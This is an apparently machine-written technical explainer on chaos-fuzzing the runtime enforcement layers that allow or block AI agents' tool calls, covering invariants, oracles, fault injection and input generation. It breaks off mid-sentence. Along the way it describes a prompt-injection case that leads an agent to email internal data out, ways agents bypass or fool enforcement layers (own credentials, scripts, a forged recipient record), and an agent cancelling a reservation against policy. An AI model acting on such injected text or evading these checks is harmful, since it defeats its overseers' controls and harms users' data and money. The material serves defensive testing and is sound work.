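# Chaos fuzzing of runtime safety enforcement layers for AI agents

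## What a runtime enforcement layer is and how chaos fuzzing tests it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps toward a goal and ordinary software carries them out, such as reading files, sending messages, querying databases, or running code. A runtime enforcement layer is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action the agent proposes before the action takes effect. Developers add such layers because a model usually but not always follows its instructions, and because the documents an agent reads can contain instructions of their own. In chaos fuzzing, a test program sends the layer random requests in random order, makes the components the layer depends on fail while it is running, and checks after every step that the layer's safety rules still hold.

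### From a proposed call to an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that contains the name of a tool (such as one that sends email) and its arguments (the recipient and the body). The surrounding program parses the message, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The enforcement layer acts after the program parses the message and before it runs the tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "candidate action" for a call at this stage, which the system is about to execute but a monitor may still block.

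In their running example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a sensitive internal file, and then proposes an email to an external recipient. The layer has to track what the agent read earlier because checking the tool's name against a list isn't enough: the same tool would be harmless for a message that drew only on public documents. Many enforcement layers therefore keep state, such as past events, units already used, and approvals already given. A crash or a lost write can corrupt that state and cause the layer to apply sound rules to wrong facts.

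Knowing that the layer permitted a call also doesn't show what the call did. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) distinguishes whether the layer permitted a call, whether the call had an effect, and whether the caller has acceptable evidence of that effect. In one of the paper's fault tests, the tool acted but its reply was then lost. An independent observer recorded the effect, but the controller could only return "unknown". A caller that took the missing reply as proof of failure might send the same payment again.

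Some layers do more than immediately allow or deny an action. *Sapien* (2026) describes an enforcer that returns each denial to the agent, so that the agent can correct itself without involving the user. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) can also hold an effect in a staging area and defer its decision until the effect would become irreversible. Deferral gives the monitor more information, but it also leaves more operations unfinished when something crashes.

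### Where the layer sits

The simplest place to put the checks is inside the agent's own process. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes integrations that hook into the extension points of existing agent frameworks, such as LangChain's callback handlers, so that a developer can add the checks in a few lines of code. But the agent and the checks then share memory, so any code the agent manages to run in that process can overwrite the checks. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) therefore puts its checks in a separate process.

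An enforcement layer that runs in a separate process has its own memory, and the agent can reach it only by sending messages. The Microsoft toolkit also allows this arrangement. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes the policy engine running in a second container beside the agent's, with the two exchanging messages over localhost, a connection that stays inside the machine. Separation helps only if the agent has no other way to reach the tool. An agent that holds its own credentials for an email provider, for example, can bypass the layer. The connection between the two processes can also fail, a risk that a function call inside one process does not have.

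Both placements check the tool call and nothing after it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script containing a "git commit" command and later asks to run it. A check on tool calls inspects only the request to run the script, not the commit inside it. ActPlane puts its checks in the operating system's kernel, which handles every program start, file access and network connection, whichever process caused it. These checks slowed agent workloads by 1.9 percent and a heavier job, building an operating system kernel, by up to 8.4 percent.

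On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives. They credit its coverage of indirect paths, but one of the alternatives also worked inside the kernel and lacked only ActPlane's explanatory messages to the agent, so coverage cannot fully explain the result. Enforcement inside the kernel also has gaps. A rule against the git command misses a Git client that the agent wrote itself, although that client's file writes and connections stay visible. Operating-system events are also much lower-level than the terms in which people write rules. *Tether* (2026) tries to address this by tracing system calls and inferring actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload".

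### The reference monitor

The design is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report to the US Air Force, addressed the risk that when users with different security clearances shared a computer, any of them might write a hostile program. Its most promising idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses.

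Anderson set three requirements for that mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since whoever can alter it controls everything behind it. It must always run. If a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the requirements themselves. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson gave GCOS III, an operating system of the time, as an example that failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the system switched that check off while its supervisor worked on the user's behalf. The supervisor therefore had to meet the requirements too, but with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. Anderson called the software part of such a mechanism a "security kernel". A safety kernel applies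 the same idea to AI. It is a small enforcement layer, usually a separate process, that designers intend the whole system's safety to depend on.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for ARM, a proxy between a model's client program and its tool server. Every call passes through the proxy, the proxy runs in its own process, and a tester can examine its four deterministic policy stages one at a time. The first claim holds only if the proxy is the only path to the tools, as the paper's deployment model assumes. The third claim relies on examining the stages separately, which doesn't show how they behave together when something around them fails. Random tests sample that joint behavior. They are less complete than Anderson required, but a layer that depends on a database, a clock and a network is usually too complex to analyze completely.

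Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) cite the Morris worm as a warning in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. The worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, persuaded the security field that a system can satisfy its local correctness assumptions and still fail on an open network. Since then, the field's doctrine has been never to rely on a single layer of defense.

Most designs also separate the component that decides whether the policy permits an action from the component that holds the action and then releases or blocks it. In the access-control standard XACML, these are called the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. In the system of Palumbo and colleagues, instrumentation intercepts the candidate action and a separate monitor evaluates the policy, which the user writes as logical rules. Their guarantee also depends on two conditions outside those rules.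 The instrumentation must intercept the action before any external effect occurs, and the facts that reach the policy must describe events faithfully.

Because of this split, the deciding component may crash, reply too late, or return something unreadable while the enforcing component is still waiting to act on its decision. The policy itself does not specify what should happen then. A fail-closed layer refuses the action whenever it cannot complete the check, while a fail-open layer lets it through. A programmer can make a layer fail-open by accident, for instance by catching an error and carrying on.

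### Fuzzing, fault injection and their combination

Testing usually starts with unit tests, which run one small piece of a program on an input the programmer chose and compare the output with the result the programmer expected. They therefore cover only situations that somebody thought of. For example, a unit test might request a forbidden tool and check that the enforcement layer refuses.

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. It usually needs a harness, which NIST's *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) describes as the code that feeds the generated inputs to the software under test. (In writing about agents, "harness" can also mean the software around a model.) The method got its name at the University of Wisconsin, after noise on a telephone line during a storm added stray characters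 to a researcher's commands and crashed the programs that received them. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So then fed random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of UNIX. On the six versions they tested broadly, between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the programs crashed or hung.

Their pass mark was deliberately low. In UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program passes if it neither crashes nor hangs, even if its response makes no sense. That standard is nearly useless for an enforcement layer, because a layer can let a forbidden payment through without crashing. The tester has to supply invariants, which are statements that must be true after every step of every run, such as "no call goes out while the kill switch is on". A run is a violation if an invariant is false after any step. The oracle is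 the part of the harness that decides whether what happened was correct.

Fault injection means deliberately making a component fail, stall or return bad data to see how the rest of the system responds. It comes from research on dependable computing. *A Praise for Defensive Programming* (2018) lists early tools such as FERRARI, FINE and DOCTOR. DOCTOR could imitate memory, processor and communication faults. Chaos engineering applies fault injection to whole running services. Engineers predict that a service will keep working, cause a failure, and check whether they were right. The practice grew out of Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix began using around 2010 to shut down its own servers at random so that its engineers would build services that survived the loss.

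"Chaos fuzzing" is a descriptive label for combining fuzzing and fault injection in one randomized run and checking invariants to decide whether the system passes. No standard defines it. The combination is old. Miller and colleagues already mention tests of network protocols in which a module in the data stream randomly destroys or alters packets. *No Peer, no Cry* (2024) tests one of two communicating programs by injecting faults into the other, which then sends slightly wrong messages. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) tests a security boundary, the sandbox inside the JavaScript engine V8. The fuzzer's random bytes serve as the faults. They alter values that trusted code loads from untrusted memory, changing anything from a single bit to the entire value.

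Even so, fault injection and fuzzing are mostly done separately. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) finds that the two have developed largely in parallel in chip testing. It argues for combining them because fault injection controls where and when faults occur, while fuzzing explores many inputs and states. Agent software shows the same division. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, the manual for a program that coordinates several agents, describes its fault-injection toolkit as "not a security fuzzer". Microsoft lists continuous fuzzing among its toolkit's tests, and mosiddi describes nine fault-injection templates in the same toolkit, but neither post describes a run that combines them.

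### A toy layer

As an example, imagine a small layer that has a list of allowed tools (search, email and pay), a budget of 100 units, a log, and a kill switch that lets an operator make it refuse all further actions. Each request comes with the number of units it would use. The fuzzer drives the layer with ten operations.

| Operation | Who starts it | What the layer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Agent | Give the call an identifier. Refuse it if the tool is not on the list, the kill switch is on, or the cost exceeds the remaining budget; otherwise mark it as pending. |
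| Approve | Operator | Mark a pending call as approved. |
| Execute | Agent | Repeat the checks, charge the cost, and release the approved call to the tool. |
| Report result | Tool | Log success, failure or "unknown". The charge stands in every case. |
| Retry | Agent | Repeat the checks on tool and kill switch, then send a call with an unknown outcome again under its old identifier, at no new charge. The tool acts at most once per identifier. |
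| Cancel | Agent or operator | Withdraw a call that has not yet gone out. |
| Change policy | Operator | Add a tool to the list or take one off. |
| Trip kill switch | Operator | Refuse every further action until a reset. |
| Reset | Operator | Set the spent units to zero, turn the kill switch off and discard open calls. Keep the log. |
| Restart | Operator or a crash | Stop the layer's process, start it again, and reload everything from storage unchanged. |

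Most of this has a counterpart in real systems. An example policy from mosiddi limits an agent to 100 calls a minute and requires two approvals, with a 30-minute timeout, before a deletion. The charging rule follows *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents in which an attempt counts against its quota once the monitor admits it, even if its outcome is never known. Reset and restart bugs are easy to confuse, as are the two operations themselves. A reset is supposed to turn off the kill switch, but a restart that turns it off has a bug, because it undoes an operator's emergency stop.

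With ten operations to choose from at each step, an eight-step run has 10⁸ (100 million) possible sequences, too many to test by hand. Varying costs or breaking components adds more cases.

### The loop

Chaos fuzzing repeats six steps, here with one run against the toy layer:

1. Generate. A random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed, picks operations and arguments. In this run it picks request, approve and execute for a payment of 60 units, then the same three for another payment of 60.
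2. Inject. The generator also picks a fault and its moment. During the first "execute", storage rejects the write that should record the 60 spent units.
3. Execute. The harness runs the six operations on the real layer, with a stand-in for the payment service so that no money moves.
4. Observe. The harness collects the layer's answers and its log, and separately the calls that reached the stand-in.
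5. Check. After every operation the oracle evaluates the invariants, among them this one: the calls released since the last reset cost no more than 100 units in total.
6. Save. If an invariant is false, the harness stores the seed, the operations, the faults and the version of the layer.

Suppose the layer ignores the failed write and releases the first payment anyway. The invariant still holds, since 60 is less than 100. When the second payment arrives, the stored counter is still zero, so the layer computes 0 + 60 ≤ 100 and releases that payment too. The stand-in has now received payments totaling 120 units, which violates the invariant.

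The test needed both the fault and the second payment to expose this failure. Without the fault, the layer refuses the second payment because 60 + 60 exceeds 100. With the fault but only one payment, the total stays at 60. The test also had to observe the total independently of the layer, whose own counter reads 60 at the end, so an oracle that relied on that counter would have passed the run. A fail-closed version of the layer would release a payment only after the write had succeeded.

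Saving the seed may not be enough to reproduce a violation, because the seed fixes only what the harness chooses. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists other sources of randomness, including the order in which the operating system schedules processes, the clock and shared files. If the harness does not control or record these, the same seed may give a different run.

### Testing the layer or testing the agent

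Many tools inject faults around agents for purposes other than testing the enforcement layer. *AgentCheck* (2026) alters tool responses to study the agent, and *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults at an agent's boundaries to find out whether its telemetry reveals them. The faults can be identical to those in a chaos fuzzing run. For example, when the reply to a payment request is lost, someone testing the agent looks at whether the model checks the account before trying again, or tells the user that the payment failed. To test the layer, they would assume that the model retries without checking, and see whether the layer lets a second payment through.

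The generator stands in for the agent, so testing the layer does not require a language model. Runs take little compute, and the generator can send sequences that a sensible model would rarely produce, such as an "execute" after a "cancel" or a "retry" straight after someone trips the kill switch. With a careful agent, a defect in handling these sequences can go unnoticed for months because the agent never sends the one that triggers it.

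## Turning safety rules into properties a machine can check

Without an oracle to judge whether an action should have been allowed, a fuzzer finds only crashes, so it misses wrongly allowed actions, which don't cause any. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that canceled a reservation against policy. The call succeeded, the database changed, and the conversation ended politely. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this kind of damage silent state corruption and notes that it can make the agent's task unrecoverable.

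Someone has to specify what a test oracle should check. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) counts this among the most significant challenges in software testing, because developers often have no detailed specification of what a program should do. Enforcement layers are easier than most programs in this respect, because people write their rules in advance and many of those rules forbid some event outright.

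### Safety and liveness

A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "No payment goes out while the kill switch is on." A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "Every request eventually gets an answer."

A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates P. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. For example, if the property is that every request eventually gets an answer, a request that has waited an hour may still get one in the next second, so watching only a finite part of a run cannot establish a violation.

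A fuzzer's runs are all finite, so they can expose violations of safety properties but never of liveness properties. The usual remedy is to add a deadline, because "every request gets an answer within 20 steps" is a safety property that a 21-step run can refute.

The same distinction limits what an enforcement layer can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes only one run, so whether a run is allowed can't depend on other runs. It doesn't know what the later steps will be, so it has to stop a run whose beginning is unacceptable, even if those steps would have corrected it. It also has to stop a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.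 Policies that allow or forbid a step based on earlier events, as most rules for agents do, belong to this class (Basin, 2012).

Schneider's example of a policy outside the class is that a seller must deliver a service once the customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, so the seller can simply do nothing. Ray (2026) finds a similar limit for agents' tool calls in *What Can Be Enforced?*. A layer that must allow or block each call on the spot cannot enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". It can't undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment also blocks harmless runs in which the confirmation would have followed. A monitor able to hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

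Not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can't stop time from passing. A test can still check it, because the harness only has to detect a violation, not prevent it.

Rules can also be hard to check because they depend on a classifier that can make mistakes. One of Ray's example policies forbids emails with personal data to unapproved recipients, and only a classifier can decide whether a text contains personal data. His other two policies, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, depend only on recorded facts, as do the toy layer's rules.

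### Five invariants for the toy layer

Each operation in a run is one step, numbered from 1. Let out(t, c) mean that call c reached the tool at step t, approve(t, c) that the operator approved c while it was pending, and cancel(t, c) that someone withdrew c before it reached the tool. Let trip(t) mean that the kill switch was tripped at step t, and reset(t) that it was reset. The set log(t) contains the calls that have a log entry after step t. Let fail(t, c) mean that the layer could not complete its check of c at step t, and permit(t, c) that it accepted or released c at that step. The symbols ∃, ∧, ∨, ¬ and → mean "there is", "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Each formula must hold for every step t and every call c.

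| Invariant | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No execution without a prior valid approval | out(t, c) → ∃s < t [approve(s, c) ∧ ¬∃u (s < u < t ∧ (cancel(u, c) ∨ reset(u)))] |
| Budget | Total spending never above 100 | Σ cost(c) ≤ 100, summed over the distinct calls that went out after the last reset, up to step t |
| Kill switch | No execution while the kill switch is on | out(t, c) → ¬∃s < t [trip(s) ∧ ¬∃u (s < u < t ∧ reset(u))] |
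| Log | Every execution logged | out(s, c) ∧ s ≤ t → c ∈ Log(t) |
| Failed check | No approval by the layer when the check failed | fail(t, c) → ¬permit(t, c) |

The formulas are more precise than the rules stated in words. The approval invariant has the same c on both sides because otherwise the operator's approval of a search would cover a payment. The budget invariant adds up distinct calls rather than messages, so a free retry doesn't raise a false alarm. In the kill-switch formula, only trips and resets change the switch's state, so a layer that loses this state when it restarts will violate the formula at the next call.

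In the table, "every execution logged" requires the log entry to exist at the end of the step and at every later step. It could also have meant "logged eventually", but no finite run can refute that. A layer that releases the call before writing the log entry will pass until a crash happens between the two.

The last invariant needs a definition of failure. For Dobrin and Chmiel, a check has failed if the control is unreachable, returns an error, or sends a response that the caller cannot parse or whose signature does not verify. Other designs define failure differently. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for writing access rules, ignores any rule whose evaluation raises an error. A "forbid" rule that misspells an attribute name therefore has no effect, and a "permit" rule can still let the request through. Cedar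 has a separate validator that finds such mistakes beforehand. A tester has to decide whether an ignored rule counts as a failed check, because the oracle's result depends on it.

Published rules for agents often have the same form as the approval invariant. A rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) requires an agent to call an authentication tool before making certain other calls. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) write □∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)), where □ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at some point so far". They replayed recorded agent runs against five rules of this kind. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

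The problem was in the AgentDojo recordings, not the formulas. The recordings contained no approvals, so every deletion or payment counted as unapproved, and a plain list of risky tools would have given the same results. A fuzzing harness issues the approvals itself, so it avoids this problem as long as it records which call each approval was for.

### The layer that refuses everything

If a programmer replaced the whole toy layer with one line that answers "refuse", all five invariants would hold in every run, however long the fuzzer worked. No call would ever go out, so the approval, kill-switch and log formulas would have nothing to apply to. Spending would stay at zero, and the layer would never permit a call after a failed check.

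A layer that blocks every action enforces any safety policy. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces every looser one, and that the strictest policy forbids all runs. Ray therefore separates two requirements. A layer is sound if nothing it lets through breaks the policy, and transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a run that complies with the policy.

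The test needs a sixth property to cover transparency. When the agent asks to execute an approved call that has not yet gone out, the call must go out in that step if its tool is on the list, the kill switch is off, the cost fits the remaining budget and no fault is active. The exception for faults allows fail-closed refusals, but a layer that locks up after its first fault and never recovers would also pass if the harness kept some fault active from then on. A harness should therefore clear its faults at some point and require the layer to accept legitimate calls again within a fixed number of steps.

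Wrongful refusals occur in practice. Im tested three kinds of gates meant to stop an agent from making forbidden changes to a database, and found no significant reduction in those changes. In the episodes he traced, the gates read a summary that omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, so they rejected valid requests. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel permitted 296 harmless changes in the same run in which it refused 704 attacks, so its result did not come from refusing everything.

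### Models, second versions and related requests

Invariants cover only what somebody thought to state. Three other kinds of oracle work without a separate formula for each rule.

A reference model is a simple program that does the same job as the real one. For the toy layer, it could keep the tool list, the spent units, the open calls and the kill switch in ordinary variables, with no storage, network or parallel work. The harness sends every operation to both programs and compares their answers and state. Suppose the real layer wrongly charges for retries, and the agent retries a 30-unit call whose outcome is unknown. The model now records 30 units spent and the real layer records 60, so the harness finds the defect immediately. The sixth property would find it only if a later request was large enough for the layer to refuse it wrongly.

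Disselkoen and colleagues tested Cedar this way. Their model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code, and they run both on millions of random policies and requests. Disagreements between the two revealed 10 of the 21 bugs that their random tests found. A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. In one case the model was at fault because it rejected a valid network address. In another, the two measured the length of a text differently, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users. The tests also missed bugs. For example, the production code evaluated one operator incorrectly, but the generator never produced an input that exposed the error. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) argues that such tests only sample the agreement between model and code. It instead generates the enforcement code from the specification, with a machine-checked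 proof that the two correspond. This approach requires a less expressive policy language.

Faults can make a correct layer disagree with the model. If storage rejects a write, the layer refuses the call, but a model without storage allows it. The harness has to include the fault in the model's input, or accept either decision for that step and then update the model's state to match what happened.

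If no model exists, the harness can compare two full implementations, such as the old and new versions of the layer. For example, suppose an agent requests a search at a cost of −60 units. The old version rejects the request, but the new one accepts it and subtracts the cost, raising the agent's balance from 100 to 160 units. The budget invariant still holds because its sum includes the −60. Comparing the versions reveals the error without a rule about negative costs. But two versions often share flaws, especially when one is a translation of the other. When Dobrin and Chmiel moved their kernel from Python to Rust, they compared both versions on 1,000 generated requests, but this test could not reveal a mistake present in both.

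Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of a 1998 report, proposed deriving new tests from tests that had already passed. The tester may not know the correct output for either test, but does know how the two outputs must relate. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes these relations as necessary properties, which testers usually take from the specification.

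One such relation for an enforcement layer is that adding a deny rule must never make the layer allow a request it would otherwise refuse. If A(P) is the set of requests that the layer allows under policy P, and d is a deny rule, then A(P ∪ {d}) must be contained in A(P). *AgentKernel* (2026) lists a similar security invariant, that combining policies can only narrow permissions. To test the relation on the toy layer, the harness sends an email request, adds the rule "deny payments above 50", and sends the same request again. If the layer refused the request the first time and allows it the second, it is combining rules incorrectly.

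The relation holds for one request in one state, but it can fail over a whole run. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 units requests two payments of 60 to different recipients. Without the deny rule, the layer allows the first payment and refuses the second because it would exceed the budget. With a rule that denies only the first recipient, the layer refuses the first payment, which leaves the full budget available, and correctly allows the second. A harness that compared whole runs would wrongly report this as a violation. The harness should instead save the layer's state and send the same request from that state under both policies.

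Another relation is that an agent should not get a better result by leaving information out of a request. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) discusses this requirement. If the toy layer refuses a payment of 160 units but accepts the same payment with the cost field missing, it is probably treating a missing cost as zero.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Developers can look for missing invariants by going through the policy line by line. *Soteria* (2026) does this by hand for rules about agents that change data, checking that each rule enforceable on the sequence of tool calls has at least one formal specification. Checking the toy layer in the same way shows that none of its five invariants covers the rule that it must refuse tools that are not on the list. The missing invariant is that when a call goes out, its tool is on the list at that moment.

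That method finds only what the policy already contains. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's safety engineering method, starts from the harm instead. As *RL-STPA* (2026) summarizes it, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each control action could cause a hazard and why that might happen, and turn the answers into requirements. For each action they consider four cases: it is missing when needed, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

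The wrong-time case applies to the toy layer's reset. A payment of 60 units goes out, its reply is lost, and the operator resets the layer before anyone knows the outcome. The agent can now spend another 100 units, so 160 may leave the account within moments. The budget invariant still holds because it counts only spending since the last reset, and the layer has followed its specification. This suggests a new rule that the layer should either refuse a reset while any outcome is unknown or carry the amount of that call over into the new budget.

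Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. They listed the people affected, what each of them values, and the loss if the agent fails to respect it. For example, the user values privacy, and the agent might mention a medical appointment when it emails colleagues to move a meeting. This led to a rule that an email must exclude details private to anyone but its recipient. Another rule requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. Because of Schneider's limit, a layer can refuse all other calls until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the agent send them. Doshi and colleagues also checked a formal model of their design and confirmed that the rules still allowed some harmless runs.

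The method also works on the software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to a tool that helps engineers write safety analyses with a language model. The hazards it found included a model call that nobody logs and a set of governing principles that changes between runs. Each hazard led to a constraint, and the paper links the resulting principles to the specific places in the code that enforce them.

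Testers can also use STPA to choose which faults to inject. Nino (2026), in *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering*, argues that random failures alone are not enough to anticipate losses, and used STPA to plan experiments on a bank's conversational agent. One hazard was that the layer between the agent and the bank might time out while the agent still tried to commit the transaction. The planned experiment delays calls to the bank by five seconds and checks both the agent's logs and the bank's systems. The plan defines failure as a reported timeout with no transaction, which is a loss of service. A reported timeout with a completed transaction is more dangerous because it can lead to a second payment, and it needs its own invariant.

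### Observing the effect

All of these oracles depend on an accurate history, as Schneider's monitors do. He notes that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If out(t, c) meant "the layer returned 'allow'", the invariants would check only whether the layer's responses were consistent with each other. A layer could return "refuse" and still pass the call on, or return "allow" once and send the payment twice under two identifiers. Its responses and its log would look correct in both cases. The harness therefore has to take out(t, c) from the stand-in for the payment service.

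Im measured how much an oracle can miss without this information. He ran 2,160 episodes with airline and retail agents and recorded every write to the database. Human annotators confirmed a forbidden write in 11 episodes. A language model that judged the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the setup, even though it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged an episode twice. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a write with whether one had occurred.

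Even when enforcement runs in a separate process, a test may check only the authorization decision. Dobrin and Chmiel say their containment test relies on the kernel's authorization decisions, and that they did not confirm whether the changes it authorized took lasting effect.

The record must also come from a source the agent cannot write to. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged payments to any recipient who had not appeared in earlier account data. When they planted one correctly formatted line naming the attacker as a known recipient, the rule stopped flagging 94 percent of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. It flagged all 403 again once they restricted it to answers from lookups the agent had actually made. An attacker could still evade the restricted rule by also forging the lookup or by taking over the tool that answers it.

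Im's program checks whether a write occurred but not which one, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation passes if the task called for a cancellation. To catch such errors, the toy layer's payment stand-in should record the identifier, recipient and amount of every call, and the harness should compare them with what the operator approved.

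## Generating requests and sequences, and reducing a failure to its cause

An oracle can check only the runs that the generator produces. In a typical enforcement layer, a request must pass several checks. A parser turns the incoming bytes into fields. A token check verifies a signature or other credential that proves who sent or approved the request. A policy matcher compares the tool and its arguments with the rules. Finally, a state machine, which tracks approvals, spending and the kill switch, determines whether this step may follow the earlier ones. A request that fails one check never reaches the next, so building more knowledge of requests into the generator lets it test later checks.

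| Generator | What it has to know | Part of the layer it mainly exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | Nothing | Parser |
| Mutation | Some valid requests | Parser, and the policy matcher if the request stays readable |
| Grammar | The format of every request | Policy matcher, and the token check if the harness can sign |
| Coverage guidance | Which parts of the layer's code each input runs | Rarely used code in any of these checks |
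| Stateful generation | Which operations return identifiers and which need them | State machine |

### From random bytes to well-formed requests

Suppose the toy layer reads messages such as `{"op":"execute","id":7}`. A string of 23 random bytes matches this 23-character message about once in 10⁵⁵ attempts. Other valid messages exist, but they are so rare that practically every random input stops at the parser. The parser still needs testing with random bytes, because it is the first code to handle whatever the agent sends.

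Random bytes still find bugs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) tested ten Linux utilities, each in its standard version and in a version that AI agents had written from the manual. It used 4,280 files of random data and AFL++, a fuzzer that mutates valid inputs. AFL++ found 17 of the 24 distinct failures and the random data found 11, with four in common. Of the seven that only random data found, three were in a program for which the study lists no AFL++ result, so AFL++ had a chance to find only the other four. The study checked only for crashes and hangs.

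Mutation makes small changes to a valid request. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) lists typical changes, such as copying a block of bytes to another position, overwriting a block with a fixed value, or inserting a block from a different input. Flipping a single bit can turn the tool name "pay" into "Pay". If the layer compares tool names exactly but the program behind it ignores case, a rule against "pay" misses this request.

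Mutating a signed request almost always invalidates its signature, so the token check rejects the request and the policy matcher never runs. The harness therefore needs a test key to sign each request again after changing it. To test the token check itself, the harness should issue correctly signed tokens that are wrong in one respect, because random changes would test little more than the signature comparison. For example, a token might have expired or belong to another call.

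Mutations work better when they follow the input's format. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) fuzzed a component whose job resembles that of an enforcement layer. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it after a verifier confirms they are safe. With an extension called BCF, a user can submit a proof when the verifier cannot confirm safety alone, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. If the checker accepts a false proof, an unsafe program can get into the kernel. Keel is a replacement checker with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a false proof.

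In four 30-minute campaigns, the harness sent about 64 million mutated proofs to both checkers, BCF and Keel, and compared their results step by step. It made the mutated proofs from about 1,700 existing ones by flipping raw bytes and by replacing whole terms, whole steps, and references to earlier terms. With these replacements, a mutated proof could get past the parser and still be wrong. A step that BCF accepted and Keel rejected was either a bug in BCF or valid reasoning that Keel does not support, and the researchers read each such step by hand.

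Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker by attempting proofs, reading the code and fuzzing. Fuzzing found five of them, including two that neither of the other methods had found, and it rediscovered two more that failed proofs had already exposed. In one of the two new bugs, the checker ignored the order of parts in a concatenation, treating AB as equal to BA. This caused no crash, so only the comparison with Keel could reveal it. In the other, the checker correctly rejected a bad step, then crashed while printing it to the error log. An enforcement layer runs similar code whenever it logs a refusal.

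Reading the code revealed the remaining six bugs. One occurs only when a term is nested more than 64 levels deep, which mutations of ordinary proofs would seldom produce. Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of the 64 million inputs. The evidence for its soundness is its proof, but the fuzzing also tested assumptions behind that proof, such as the correctness of the compiler.

A grammar is a set of rules for building requests. A generator that follows these rules produces only well-formed requests and doesn't need valid examples to start from. For the toy layer, a request could combine a tool (search, email, pay or an unknown name) with a cost (−1, 0, 1, 40, 100 or 101). The 24 possible requests include values on both sides of the budget limit, where programmers often make mistakes. Developers may not have to write the grammar themselves. In *REST-ler*, Atlidakis, Godefroid and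 Polishchuk (2018) derived one automatically from a web service's interface description and filled in the fields from short lists of values.

*Chaos Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), from the vendor Authensor, gives an example configuration that tests an enforcement layer with 10,000 random file writes, file deletions, shell commands and network requests. The layer should refuse everything except writes inside the folder "src". The page reports no results, so it isn't evidence that the product passes. Most random paths are clearly inside or clearly outside that folder, so a generator has to produce harder cases deliberately, such as "src/../secrets", which starts in the permitted folder and then leaves it. The experiment also runs in a simulation mode that executes no actions, so it can check the layer's decisions but not their effects.

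### Coverage guidance

Some code runs only when a request meets several unusual conditions at once. If there are three conditions and a random change meets each one once in 1,000 attempts, blind generation needs about a billion attempts to meet all three together. Coverage guidance lets the fuzzer meet them one at a time. It records which branches of the program's code each input runs, where a branch is one outcome of a decision such as an "if". *Fuzzing with Agents* (2026) describes the loop:

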